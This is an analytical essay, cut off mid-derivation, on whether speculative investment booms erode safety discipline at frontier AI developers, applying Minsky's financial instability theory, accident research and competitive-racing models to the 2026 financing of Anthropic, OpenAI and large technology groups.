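# Do speculative investment booms weaken safety discipline at AI developers?

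## Speculative booms and internal safety controls

A speculative boom is a period in which investment rests more on expected price rises or future funding than on present income. Examples include the boom in internet companies in the late 1990s and the one in American housing in the years before 2008. In such a period, firms can raise money easily, competitors copy one another, and a firm that waits may lose its place in the market. People have long suspected that these conditions also weaken the internal controls that keep a firm from taking dangerous shortcuts. Because very large sums are now going into artificial intelligence, they suspect the same of AI developers, especially frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level.

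Safety discipline means using internal controls consistently, even when they delay or prevent something profitable. A control that stops only unprofitable projects protects nobody. In most firms, these controls are the job of a risk function, whose staff assess dangers and can object to, limit or stop the work of the revenue side, the people whose rewards depend on trades, products or growth. Discipline can fail without any change in the rules if the revenue side gets its way despite them.

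The booms in banking and crypto ended with the financial crisis of 2008 and the crypto collapses of 2022, but the AI boom, if it is speculative, is still under way.

### Minsky's hypothesis

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) is the best-known account of how good times make an economy fragile. It is a theory about debt. A firm borrows to buy buildings or machines and promises to repay the loan from future profits. The businessman negotiating the loan is enthusiastic about the profit forecasts, while the banker is skeptical. How fragile the economy becomes depends heavily on how much room for error the banker insists on.

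That room is the margin of safety, the gap a firm keeps between what it expects and what it could survive. Minsky (1991), in *Financial Crises*, described two kinds. The first is how far expected cash income exceeds promised payments. The second is how far the money the firm could raise by selling or pledging its assets exceeds what it owes. Money from shareholders widens the margin, because the firm never has to repay it and pays dividends only if it earns them.

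Minsky sorted firms into three positions by comparing their income with their debt payments. In one, which he called hedge finance, a firm's income covers both interest and principal. For example, a firm that earns 100 a year and owes 80 in combined payments could lose a fifth of its income and still pay in full.

Suppose that after some good years the same firm has borrowed more, much of it short-term, and now owes 60 in interest and 80 in principal. It can pay all the interest and 40 of the principal, but it must borrow the other 40. This is speculative finance. The business may be sound, but it depends on lenders being willing to renew the loan.

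In the final case, the firm owes 120 in interest alone. It must refinance any principal that falls due and borrow another 20 to pay the interest, so its debt grows while the business stays the same size. This is called Ponzi finance, after the swindler Charles Ponzi, although it does not require fraud.

The firm can reach this last position without starting any new projects. Suppose that in the speculative year it owed 1,000 at a floating rate of 6 per cent, which gives the 60 in interest, and paid off 40. If the rate then rises to 12.5 per cent, interest on the remaining 960 is 120. The firm borrows the missing 20, so next year's interest is 122.5 and the gap widens to 22.5. Minsky made the same point about whole economies. When a central bank tightens credit to fight inflation, firms in speculative finance become Ponzi firms, and the net worth of existing Ponzi firms disappears. Many of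 these firms try to sell assets at the same time to raise cash, and prices collapse.

Minsky allowed for a "respectable" kind of Ponzi finance. A builder whose project takes years to complete normally adds the early interest to the debt until the project earns money. So even large current losses do not prove that anyone has been reckless.

The 1992 paper summarizes this in two "theorems", neither of which is proved mathematically. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing arrangements and unstable under others. The second, for which Minsky is remembered, is that over long periods of prosperity the economy drifts from stable arrangements to unstable ones, as hedge finance shrinks in weight and speculative and Ponzi finance grow.

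This drift has two causes. Minsky argued that while hedge finance dominates, the structure of interest rates makes it profitable for firms to borrow more and to borrow short-term. The second cause is that after a stretch without a serious crisis, people conclude that present institutions are less prone to crisis than past ones, and they treat a fundamentally uncertain future as if its probabilities were known.

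Kregel (2008), in *Minsky's Cushions of Safety*, showed that banks' safety margins can shrink during a boom without any euphoria. A banker knows the future no better than anyone else, and so lends largely on a borrower's record of repayment. In a steady expansion almost everybody repays, even careless borrowers, and the records improve. The banker, though no less diligent than before, then lends to people the bank once turned away or accepts thinner margins from old customers, and other banks do the same. Suppose the banker's rule is to require a margin of two standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary around their average). If the standard deviation of a borrower's income used to be 15, the required margin was 30. If the measured figure is 5 after ten quiet years, the same rule gives a margin of 10.

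Competition pushes in the same direction. Vercelli (2009), in *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans*, built a small model around two ratios. The liquidity ratio *k* is a firm's current payments divided by its current receipts. The solvency ratio *k\** applies the same comparison to the periods ahead, and a firm with *k\** above 1 is insolvent in all but name. Each firm tries to keep *k\** below a ceiling of 1 − μ, so that μ is its margin of safety. The model then consists of two equations:

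growth rate of *k* = α[(1 − μ) − *k\**]

growth rate of *k\** = β(*k* − 1)

Here α and β are positive numbers for the speed of adjustment. While *k\** is well below the ceiling, competition drives the firm to pay out more relative to what it takes in, so *k* rises. Once *k* passes 1, the firm runs a deficit, its debts grow, and *k\** rises. When *k\** exceeds the ceiling, the firm becomes alarmed and cuts back. This cycle repeats endlessly and doesn't depend on euphoria. Vercelli defined a firm's fragility as the size of the smallest shock that would bankrupt it, and in some phases of the cycle a very small shock is enough. An important limitation here is that the model keeps the margin μ fixed, whereas Minsky thought that success erodes it. In 1975 he had written that "success breeds daring" as the memory of past disaster fades.

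Vercelli wrote partly to answer critics such as the economist James Tobin, who had accused Minsky of "implicit theorizing", meaning that he never fully spelled out his assumptions. The criticism is fair, and it makes statistical tests more valuable. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) reports the broadest test, which matched stock-market data for 60 countries, going back 211 years in the longest case, with 259 banking crises. It measured how far share-price volatility in each country lay above or below a trend estimated only from past data. Long spells of unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. The effect was largest when the calm lasted five years: a 1 per cent fall in volatility below trend then went with a 1.01 per cent increase in the probability of a crisis. Lending and bank leverage (assets relative to the owners' capital),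 for which the data cover shorter periods, both rose after the calm, as Minsky would have expected.

This is good evidence that calm leads to more financial risk, but it isn't evidence about risk officers, because nobody counted them. Danielsson and colleagues also pointed to a mechanism, from earlier work by Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin, that is directly relevant to internal controls. Banks use measured volatility when applying their risk limits. If volatility halves, a trading desk that may hold any position with an estimated loss under 10 million can roughly double its position under the same written limit.

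### From debt to safety controls

Minsky wrote about debt and did not address whether a product is safe to release. Extending his theory to safety controls is a hypothesis.

The idea of a margin of safety extends fairly naturally from lending to AI development. A second round of tests, a waiting period before launch and a reviewer with the power to object are all margins of safety. Developers notice the burden of these controls every week but can't see the benefits as long as nothing goes wrong. Like a repaid loan, a release without an accident looks like proof of competence, though it may owe more to favorable conditions.

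Safety researchers have reached a similar view by studying accidents. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described the staff of a hazardous business as working within three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload and the limit of safe operation. Management pushes staff away from economic failure, and their own wish to save effort pushes them away from an unbearable workload, so they drift toward the limit of safe operation. Hazardous industries guard that limit with several layers of defence. A breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold, so nobody notices it, and the layers decay together. Rasmussen's main example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, truck companies had loaded too much cargo, and the operator had carried too many passengers and put the crew under time pressure.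 Each saw only its own small saving.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation that breaks a rule without consequences comes to treat the breach as normal. The Challenger space shuttle disaster is the standard case. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shared an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies the phrase to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read. Such attacks had not yet caused a headline-grabbing economic loss, and Willison wondered whether anyone would care until one did. The argument is a prediction, and no one had measured the decay in safety discipline it describes.

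The analogy with debt is imperfect in several ways. A borrower who cannot repay a loan finds out when it comes due, but a neglected safety check has no due date, so safety discipline might erode much further before anything corrects it. A developer funded entirely by shareholders owes no interest and so cannot be a Ponzi firm in the strict sense, however much it loses, although it may depend on the next funding round much as a speculative borrower depends on the next loan. Minsky's mechanism also depends on a period of calm. Crypto prices swung violently throughout their booms, so if the mechanism worked on crypto firms, the calm must have been an absence of disasters rather than an absence of price movements.

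In Rasmussen's account, the pressure comes from the need to save money, but money is least scarce during a boom. A firm with more capital than it can spend might hire more testers, though a boom may make time scarce.

Who bears the loss also matters. Kregel thought that the American mortgage crisis departed from Minsky's pattern because banks originated loans in order to sell them on, and so lost their interest in whether borrowers could repay. Rating agencies, which had never met the borrowers, set the margins of safety with statistical models, and the margins were too thin from the start rather than eroding slowly. AI developers may face a comparable weakness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many of the possible harms fall on third parties. When harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has less reason to pay for prevention, in a slump as well as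 a boom.

It is not settled whether booms weaken or strengthen safety discipline. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a provider that sells access to an AI model and the firms that build on it. Safety failures cost those firms money, so they pay more for access to a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. The analysis assumes that all the buyers are alike, and it covers competition between buyers, while the concern about booms is mostly about competition between developers. Still, it shows that more competition does not necessarily lead to less safety.

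### The controls in question

A bank's basic control is the risk limit, a ceiling on how much a desk may lose, lend or hold. Risk officers, led by a chief risk officer, set or enforce these limits. The Bank for International Settlements' *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* call for the chief risk officer to have enough stature, independence and resources, and direct access to the board. They also call for the board or its risk committee to approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. Without that requirement, a chief executive could override the officer's objections by threatening dismissal.

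A crypto exchange holds coins and cash for its customers, and its most important control is keeping those assets separate from its own. If it does this, customers get their property back even if the exchange fails. Outside auditors check the separation by comparing what the exchange owes its customers with what it has. FTX, an exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, had let an affiliated trading firm use its customers' money.

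AI developers test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer's safety framework is a set of published rules stating which tests and safeguards each ability requires. Both the tests and the rules depend on someone having the power to delay a release if testing reveals a problem. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but there is little evidence about how well these measures work over the long term.

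These controls serve the same function but differ in precision. A bank's limit is a number, so anyone with access to the books can see a breach. Customers' coins are either there or missing. Deciding whether a model's abilities have become dangerous takes judgement, often exercised on ambiguous results by people who know what a delay would cost. An AI developer could therefore probably weaken its controls more easily without noticing, and an outsider would find this harder to prove.

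### Signs of erosion

Bank supervisors have long faced the problem of proving that risk discipline is weakening. *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, asked banks to design their governance against "the erosion of risk management practices" as business conditions change. It told supervisors to look for things they could document, such as whether the board and senior managers track how quickly managers deal with problems that auditors and supervisors raise, and whether unusually profitable parts of the business face credible challenge. The second check is useful because people are less likely to object to a business that is making a lot of money.

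Five signs carry over to all three kinds of firm. Each of them has an innocent reading as well.

| Sign | What an observer can count | Innocent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for checks | Days between a finished product and its launch; hours that testers get | Automation has made the same tests quicker |
| Fewer resources or less rank for the risk function | Its staff relative to the revenue side; whom its head reports to and who can dismiss that person | Two teams were doing the same job |
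| Loosened written rules | Successive versions of a limit or a safety framework | The old rule guarded against a danger that does not exist |
| More exceptions | Waivers and breaches as a share of all decisions | The business has moved into cases that nobody foresaw |
| Slower detection of failures | Time from the start of a failure to its discovery | Failures have become harder to see |

Written rules are the easiest sign to follow because AI developers publish them, so they may get more attention than they deserve. The bank that doubled its position without changing its limit shows that behavior can change a lot while the written rules stay the same. Exceptions to the rules are more informative, particularly if they cluster around profitable projects, but firms seldom publish them. Rasmussen would have watched for slow detection, on the principle that no control system performs better than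 its measurements.

### Rival explanations

Suppose that several of these signs do appear at AI developers during a boom. The boom need not be the cause.

Models may be improving faster than anyone can write tests for them. If so, even a developer with modest funding and perfect discipline would test for a smaller share of the dangers each year. Distinguishing this from weakening safety discipline requires measuring effort (staff, hours and computing power for tests) as well as coverage, and ideally comparing developers with similar models but different finances. The two explanations can never be fully separated, because money from the boom also buys the computing power that improves the models.

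Closer outside scrutiny can make safety discipline appear to decline when it has not, because the number of known failures rises when journalists, regulators and independent testers look harder. The length of time failures go undiscovered helps distinguish the two explanations, since closer scrutiny should shorten it and weaker discipline should lengthen it.

Rivalry between states could weaken controls even without speculative investment. Governments increasingly treat AI as a strategic matter, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a country may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own developers if it believes other countries are not doing the same. This explanation would fit better if controls loosened after a foreign competitor's release or a government's request than if they loosened after a funding round. Crypto exchanges are a useful comparison because governments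 were not racing each other to build them.

Ordinary learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The first version of any rulebook contains useless rules, and a firm is right to drop them. One would expect such a firm to add rules as well as remove them, to give its evidence, and to be no quicker to drop a rule that blocks a lucrative launch. But Kregel's banker was learning too, from a sample in which nearly everyone repaid. Experience is a good reason to drop a rule only if it could have shown that the rule was needed, and with tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, it usually could not. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year without a certain safeguard, a firm that drops the safeguard still has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster.

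## How the AI boom is financed

Minsky's categories describe individual firms, so whether the AI boom is speculative depends on which firms one looks at. The largest fund their AI spending with profits from older businesses. Standalone developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell little besides AI, rely on money from investors, and many of the companies that build data centres borrow.

### The technology groups

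Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta do much of the spending. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, compared with roughly $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The four companies and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

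As of June 2025, capital spending took 60 per cent of these companies' operating cash flow, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. By October 2026, The Next Web reported, Alphabet and Meta were spending more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in (negative free cash flow). They have to cover the difference from savings or outside funding. Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet.

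A firm can have negative free cash flow without being speculative in Minsky's sense, because his test compares income with debt payments, and spending on a new data centre is not a debt payment. Suppose a company takes in 100 from its operations, owes 5 in interest and principal, and spends 110 on data centres. It is 15 short, but if it stopped building, its income would cover its debt payments twenty times over, so this is still hedge finance. Rent on a signed lease, however, is due even if the company stops building. If 40 of the 110 is rent that it will owe for decades, its fixed payments are 45, and a much smaller fall in income would leave it unable to meet them. The technology groups are therefore moving in the direction Minsky predicted, but from a very safe starting point.

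### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, for a total of about $79 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and that seven partners, including Google and the chip maker Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock. Investors had become somewhat more cautious since October, when *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave an anticipated value of $1.8 to $2 trillion. Still, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

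OpenAI has had a harder time raising money. In June it was considering delaying its own listing because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). By December it had moved the listing to the first half of 2027 and was now short of investors. In September it had set out to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of that.

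The two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 help explain the difference. The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese summary of what The Wall Street Journal found in investor documents. The multiples in the last row use the valuations above.

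| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 45% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit, 11% of revenue | loss, 109% of revenue |
| Valuation divided by a year's revenue at this pace | 22 | 31 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of it came from notes the company had issued that convert into its shares. The notes became more valuable as the shares did, and this increase was recorded as a loss although no cash left the company. Tully calculated that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, of which $3.45 billion remained after capital spending. On past results, Anthropic belongs in hedge finance.

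In November Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing power and running as far as 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and the total due reaches $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and in Minsky's scheme a payment that comes due regardless of income works like a debt, even if it is not a loan. Roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, however, comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments.

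Anthropic's finances suggest that it is well protected against a pause in growth but poorly protected against a lasting fall in demand. At the third-quarter pace, it takes in about $67 billion a year. If revenue never grew again, it would collect about $286 billion by the end of 2030, $166 billion less than its computing commitments for the period. To cover the gap, it has the $131 billion that Mowshowitz counted before the listing and about $105 billion from the share sales, or $236 billion in all. It could therefore survive four years without growth if wages and all other expenses came to less than $70 billion. But if revenue fell by a quarter and did not recover, the computing bill alone would use up the entire reserve. This calculation is crude, since Anthropic could borrow more or resell capacity it did not need.

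Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, a level of revenue it thinks it has about a 90% chance of exceeding. This is a margin of safety in the strict sense, but it is open to Kregel's objection because it depends on the forecast, and a forecaster who has just seen revenue multiply may set the 10th percentile too high.

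OpenAI is further along the scale. Its costs were about twice its revenue in the third quarter, even excluding $2.6 billion of share-based pay. With no operating income, it must pay any lender or landlord with money from investors. That is the cash position of a Ponzi firm, although no debt builds up to the extent that shareholders cover the gap. A full $20 billion round would cover less than two quarters of such losses, ignoring OpenAI's existing cash and the difference between an operating loss and cash spent. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in a single quarter, which is what one would hope to see in Minsky's respectable case, a builder whose project has yet to earn money. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue in October was about $50 billion by the company's own account, $20 billion below what it had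 told investors a month earlier, which gives investors a reason to doubt its forecasts.

### Circular deals

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier. *Dizzying deal delirium* (Sonnenfeld and Henriques, 2025) described a web of such deals as of October 2025. Nvidia was investing $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips, while OpenAI was taking a 10 per cent stake in Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia also owned part of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Microsoft was a large customer of CoreWeave and a major shareholder in OpenAI.

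Anthropic had to publish its main contracts with its prospectus, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one of the deals. Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover these fees with up to $42 billion of notes, which are written promises to pay later. Broadcom accepts the notes in place of rent and hands over no cash. A note carries interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a Breach Period. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so at 9 per cent a fee of $1 billion would become a debt of about $1.31 billion after three years.

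At that point Anthropic has used the chips without spending any money, and Broadcom has a larger claim on Anthropic. Both companies gain if Anthropic's business grows, but if it shrinks, Broadcom loses a customer and may not recover its loan. Anthropic warned in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

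Anthropic's case is closer to that of Minsky's builder, even though adding unpaid interest to the debt looks like Ponzi finance. Anthropic has more than $200 billion in hand, so it could pay the rent but has chosen not to. The same contract would be much more alarming if the developer lacked that reserve.

Lending to customers is an old practice, and carmakers do it routinely. But circular deals make demand harder to judge, because an order financed by the supplier is weaker evidence that the customer wants the product enough to pay for it. It therefore matters where outside money enters the circle. At Anthropic, it comes from business customers. According to Tully, 11,900 of them were each bringing in more than $100,000 a year by the time of the prospectus, up from 950 in September 2025.

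### Borrowing to build

Some firms in the boom exist only to own chips and rent them out. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (October 2026) describes plans for one, a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips with $63 billion of financing and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Three banks are arranging the loans that have first claim on the assets, and the investment firm Blackstone has committed money with second claim. Broadcom is supporting the chips' resale value up to the amount of the first-claim loans, so it carries some of the risk that used chips will be worth little.

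A company of this kind has one tenant, and its assets age quickly. If the rent repays the loans before the chips are obsolete, the arrangement is hedge finance. If some of the loans outlast the lease, the arrangement is speculative finance, because the company will need a new tenant or a new lender. Its ability to find one depends on the value of old chips, which nobody has much experience of judging.

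Oracle, which also has an established software business, faces a related problem. Sonnenfeld and Henriques reported that OpenAI had committed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue at its latest pace is $40 billion a year. Unless that grows a great deal, OpenAI can pay Oracle only if it keeps finding investors. Even if its contract is sound, Oracle may therefore depend on a customer that relies on Ponzi finance.

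### Pressure without debt

Because shareholders cannot demand their money back, a developer with a large reserve from share sales should be able to delay a release. A developer that must raise more money within the year is less free to do so. Before investors set a valuation, they will look at its growth and how its latest model compares with its rivals'. If it delays a release for another month of tests while it is raising money, it may get a lower valuation or fail to secure the investment.

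Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, although the targets are blacked out in the published contracts. A safety delay that caused Anthropic to miss a target could then directly cost it funding. There is no evidence that this has happened.

Now that Anthropic is listed, it doesn't need another funding round soon, but it has public shareholders to satisfy, which may add a different kind of pressure. Mowshowitz thought that in its prospectus the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is one reader's interpretation of a document that lawyers write defensively, and it is weak evidence of how the company behaves.

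In late 2026 OpenAI badly needed new money and Anthropic did not. If the need for funding weakens safety discipline, the signs should appear sooner and be stronger at OpenAI. If the signs are equally strong at both developers, the cause is more likely to be competition or the fixed commitments that both have taken on.

### Is it a bubble?

Some of the economists who continue Minsky's work at the Levy Economics Institute, where he spent his last years, are sure that the AI boom is financially fragile. In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, Wray identifies practices in the boom that also preceded the 2008 financial crisis: companies keep debt off their balance sheets, risky loans end up with pension funds, suppliers own shares in their customers, and lenders add unpaid interest to the loan balance. The chips that secure the debts have a short life, while Alphabet has sold 100-year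 bonds. Wray thinks trouble could start without AI failing, because financial firms have come to rely on AI spending and even a slowdown would hurt them.

Wray also argued that lenders might lose money even if AI succeeded. Profits depend on people having income to spend. If AI did most of the work and made goods almost free, prices and wages would fall together, leaving borrowers little revenue to pay debts fixed in dollars. This is an interesting argument about a fully automated economy, but it has little bearing on loans that come due before 2030.

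The shortfall in revenue is a more immediate worry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that building $500 billion of data centres a year would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and that the industry would probably fall $800 billion short. Four companies alone may now spend $740 billion in a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $107 billion a year at their latest pace. This comparison leaves out the other ways the technology groups earn money from AI, but the gap is very large.

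The best reply to the sceptics is that they have been wrong about revenue so far. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. The third-quarter results support this, even after OpenAI's correction. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose from $2.5 billion in 2025 to $33.2 billion in 2026, which counts strongly against Wray's statement that nobody expects massive revenues from AI within a few years.

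Even a company that beats every forecast can disappoint investors who paid 22 or 31 times its revenue. Most of the companies in the dot-com boom failed, even though the internet changed the world. Todd's evidence makes it much harder to call the demand for AI imaginary, but it does not show that demand will grow fast enough to pay for commitments that run to 2045.

Parts of the AI boom are speculative. OpenAI and the firms that depend on its payments need future funding, so they meet the definition. Anthropic currently covers its costs, but its future depends on growth. The technology groups could still stop building and pay what they owe.

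### If the investment pays off

Even if every data centre earned back its cost, the concern about safety controls would remain, because the boom puts pressure on them while it lasts. Managers who expect enormous profits have a stronger incentive to reach the market a month early than managers who privately doubt the business. Investors' profits also don't reflect the harm that accidents do to other people.

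A justified boom might be worse for safety than a bubble in one respect, because if the money keeps coming in, no crash reminds people to be careful. On the other hand, a company with a very valuable future has more to lose from a catastrophe, so its owners may insist on caution.

In either case, the commitments will put managers under pressure not to delay a release. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over twelve months, or about $194 million a day, and everyone asked to approve a delay will know roughly how large that bill is. A day's delay does not waste the whole sum, because the computers can serve customers with older models while a new one waits for approval.

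## Racing to be first: how time pressure cuts risk assessment

A developer with plenty of money can hire more testers, but testing still takes days, and a rival may release its own model in that time. The fear of losing those days could weaken safety discipline even at a company whose owners want it to be careful. An economic model of bank trading shows how one firm's haste can spread to all the others.

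### Checking a trade

*Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) treats risk management as learning about a danger before acting, and assumes that this takes time. Suppose a trader notices a mispriced asset. Any firm can profit from the mispricing, but the trade may hurt a particular firm, for example because another of its desks already holds too much of the asset. The firm's risk function can check for this, but the trader has to wait for the answer. Meanwhile other firms are making the same trade, and once enough of them have, the price corrects and the opportunity is gone.

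Suppose a trade brings a common gain of 2 to any firm that makes it, plus a private effect on each firm of +5 with probability 0.8 or −20 with probability 0.2. The private effect averages zero, so an unchecked trade is worth 2 on average. A firm that checks makes only the good trades, which gain 7, and avoids the bad ones, which lose 18. If the trade is still available when the check ends, checking makes it worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 on average. Checking is worthwhile if the delay leaves the firm more than about 36 per cent (2/5.6) of its original chance of getting the trade.

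Suppose a boom raises the common gain to 10. An unchecked trade is then worth 10 and a checked one 0.8 × 15 = 12, so checking is worthwhile only if the delay preserves at least 83 per cent of the original chance of making the trade. Bad trades are as common as before, but each loses 10 instead of 18, so avoiding them gains less. Missing a good trade costs 15 instead of 7.

In general, if π is the common gain, α the good private effect and ρ its probability, a firm should check when

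(chance of getting the trade with a check) / (chance without one) > π / [ρ(π + α)].

### How haste spreads

The left side of this inequality depends on what other firms do. Suppose 100 firms are looking for a trade that has room for 60 of them. A firm takes 10 minutes on average to find the trade, and a check takes another 5. If no firm checks, the trade disappears after about 9 minutes. If every firm checks, it lasts about 19 minutes, because checking delays each trade by 5 minutes and leads a fifth of the firms to turn it down.

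With a common gain of 10, checking is worthwhile if the trade lasts at least 16 minutes. Each firm should therefore check if it expects the others to check and rush if it expects them to rush, so either pattern sustains itself once established.

If all the firms check, each can expect a profit of 9, compared with 6 if none do. But if only one firm started checking while the others kept rushing, its expected profit would fall from 6 to about 4. Bouvard and Lee call this a race to the bottom. The firms are acting rationally and aren't gambling with other people's money. Each does what is best for its owners and lenders, but ignores the fact that its own speed leaves the other firms less time.

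The outcome also depends on how many firms compete for each opportunity. If 100 firms compete for a trade with room for only 40, the trade lasts about 5 minutes when no firm checks and 12 minutes when every firm does. The table shows the results for the firms in each case.

| Room in the market | Common gain of 2 | Common gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 firms | All check | Either all check or none do |
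| 40 firms | Either all check or none do | None check |

Where two patterns are possible, Bouvard and Lee determine which one occurs by giving each firm a slightly different estimate of the common gain, so that no firm can be sure what the others will do. Firms then check when the common gain is below a single cutoff and stop checking when it is above. Fiercer competition lowers the cutoff, and so does trading that becomes faster relative to checking. Both also make firms respond less to the size of the danger. At the extreme, firms check in busts and stop checking in booms, regardless of how much they would have learned from a check.

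The worst failures in the model come from tail risk. Knowing about this risk remains valuable even in a boom, but firms may still choose not to wait if the common gain is high enough, and a few of them then suffer enormous losses.

### Why money does not remove the pressure

Bouvard and Lee's model explains why pressure on safety can persist in a boom, when firms have little need to save money. If a check cost only money, a firm could spread the expense over many trades. But a check also takes time, and the delay can lose a firm more profit in a boom, when firms expect profits to be large.

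Forcing banks to hold more capital, the usual remedy for excessive risk, would therefore not solve this problem. Bouvard and Lee favored compulsory standards for risk checks, which would slow every firm at once. They also saw a case for subsidizing faster checks. In a 2012 survey they cite, major American banks needed 2 to 15 hours to estimate the possible loss on a single typical trading portfolio.

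The market for mortgage securities before 2008 fits the theory. The 15 largest American underwriters doubled their output between 2004 and 2006, and two of the most aggressive, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, then failed. But explanations based on bankers' pay or on borrowing fit the same record. Bouvard and Lee (2019) wrote in another version of the paper, *Competition Theory of Risk Management Failures*, that they knew of no rigorous evidence that tested their theory directly. The theory convincingly explains how discipline could fail without anyone wanting it to, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

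In one extension of the model, competitors' haste can instead give a firm a reason to be careful. If survivors take over the future business of a reckless firm that fails, a careful firm can gain more by outlasting its rivals when more of them rush. For AI developers, this would depend on how the public and governments reacted to an accident. Careful developers would benefit if customers moved to a rival with a better record, but would suffer if governments restricted every developer alike.

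### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

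Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to a team, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected benefit is ε*se*/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the 1/*n* chance that the team wins and the risk becomes real. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

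*s* = μ/(*en*),

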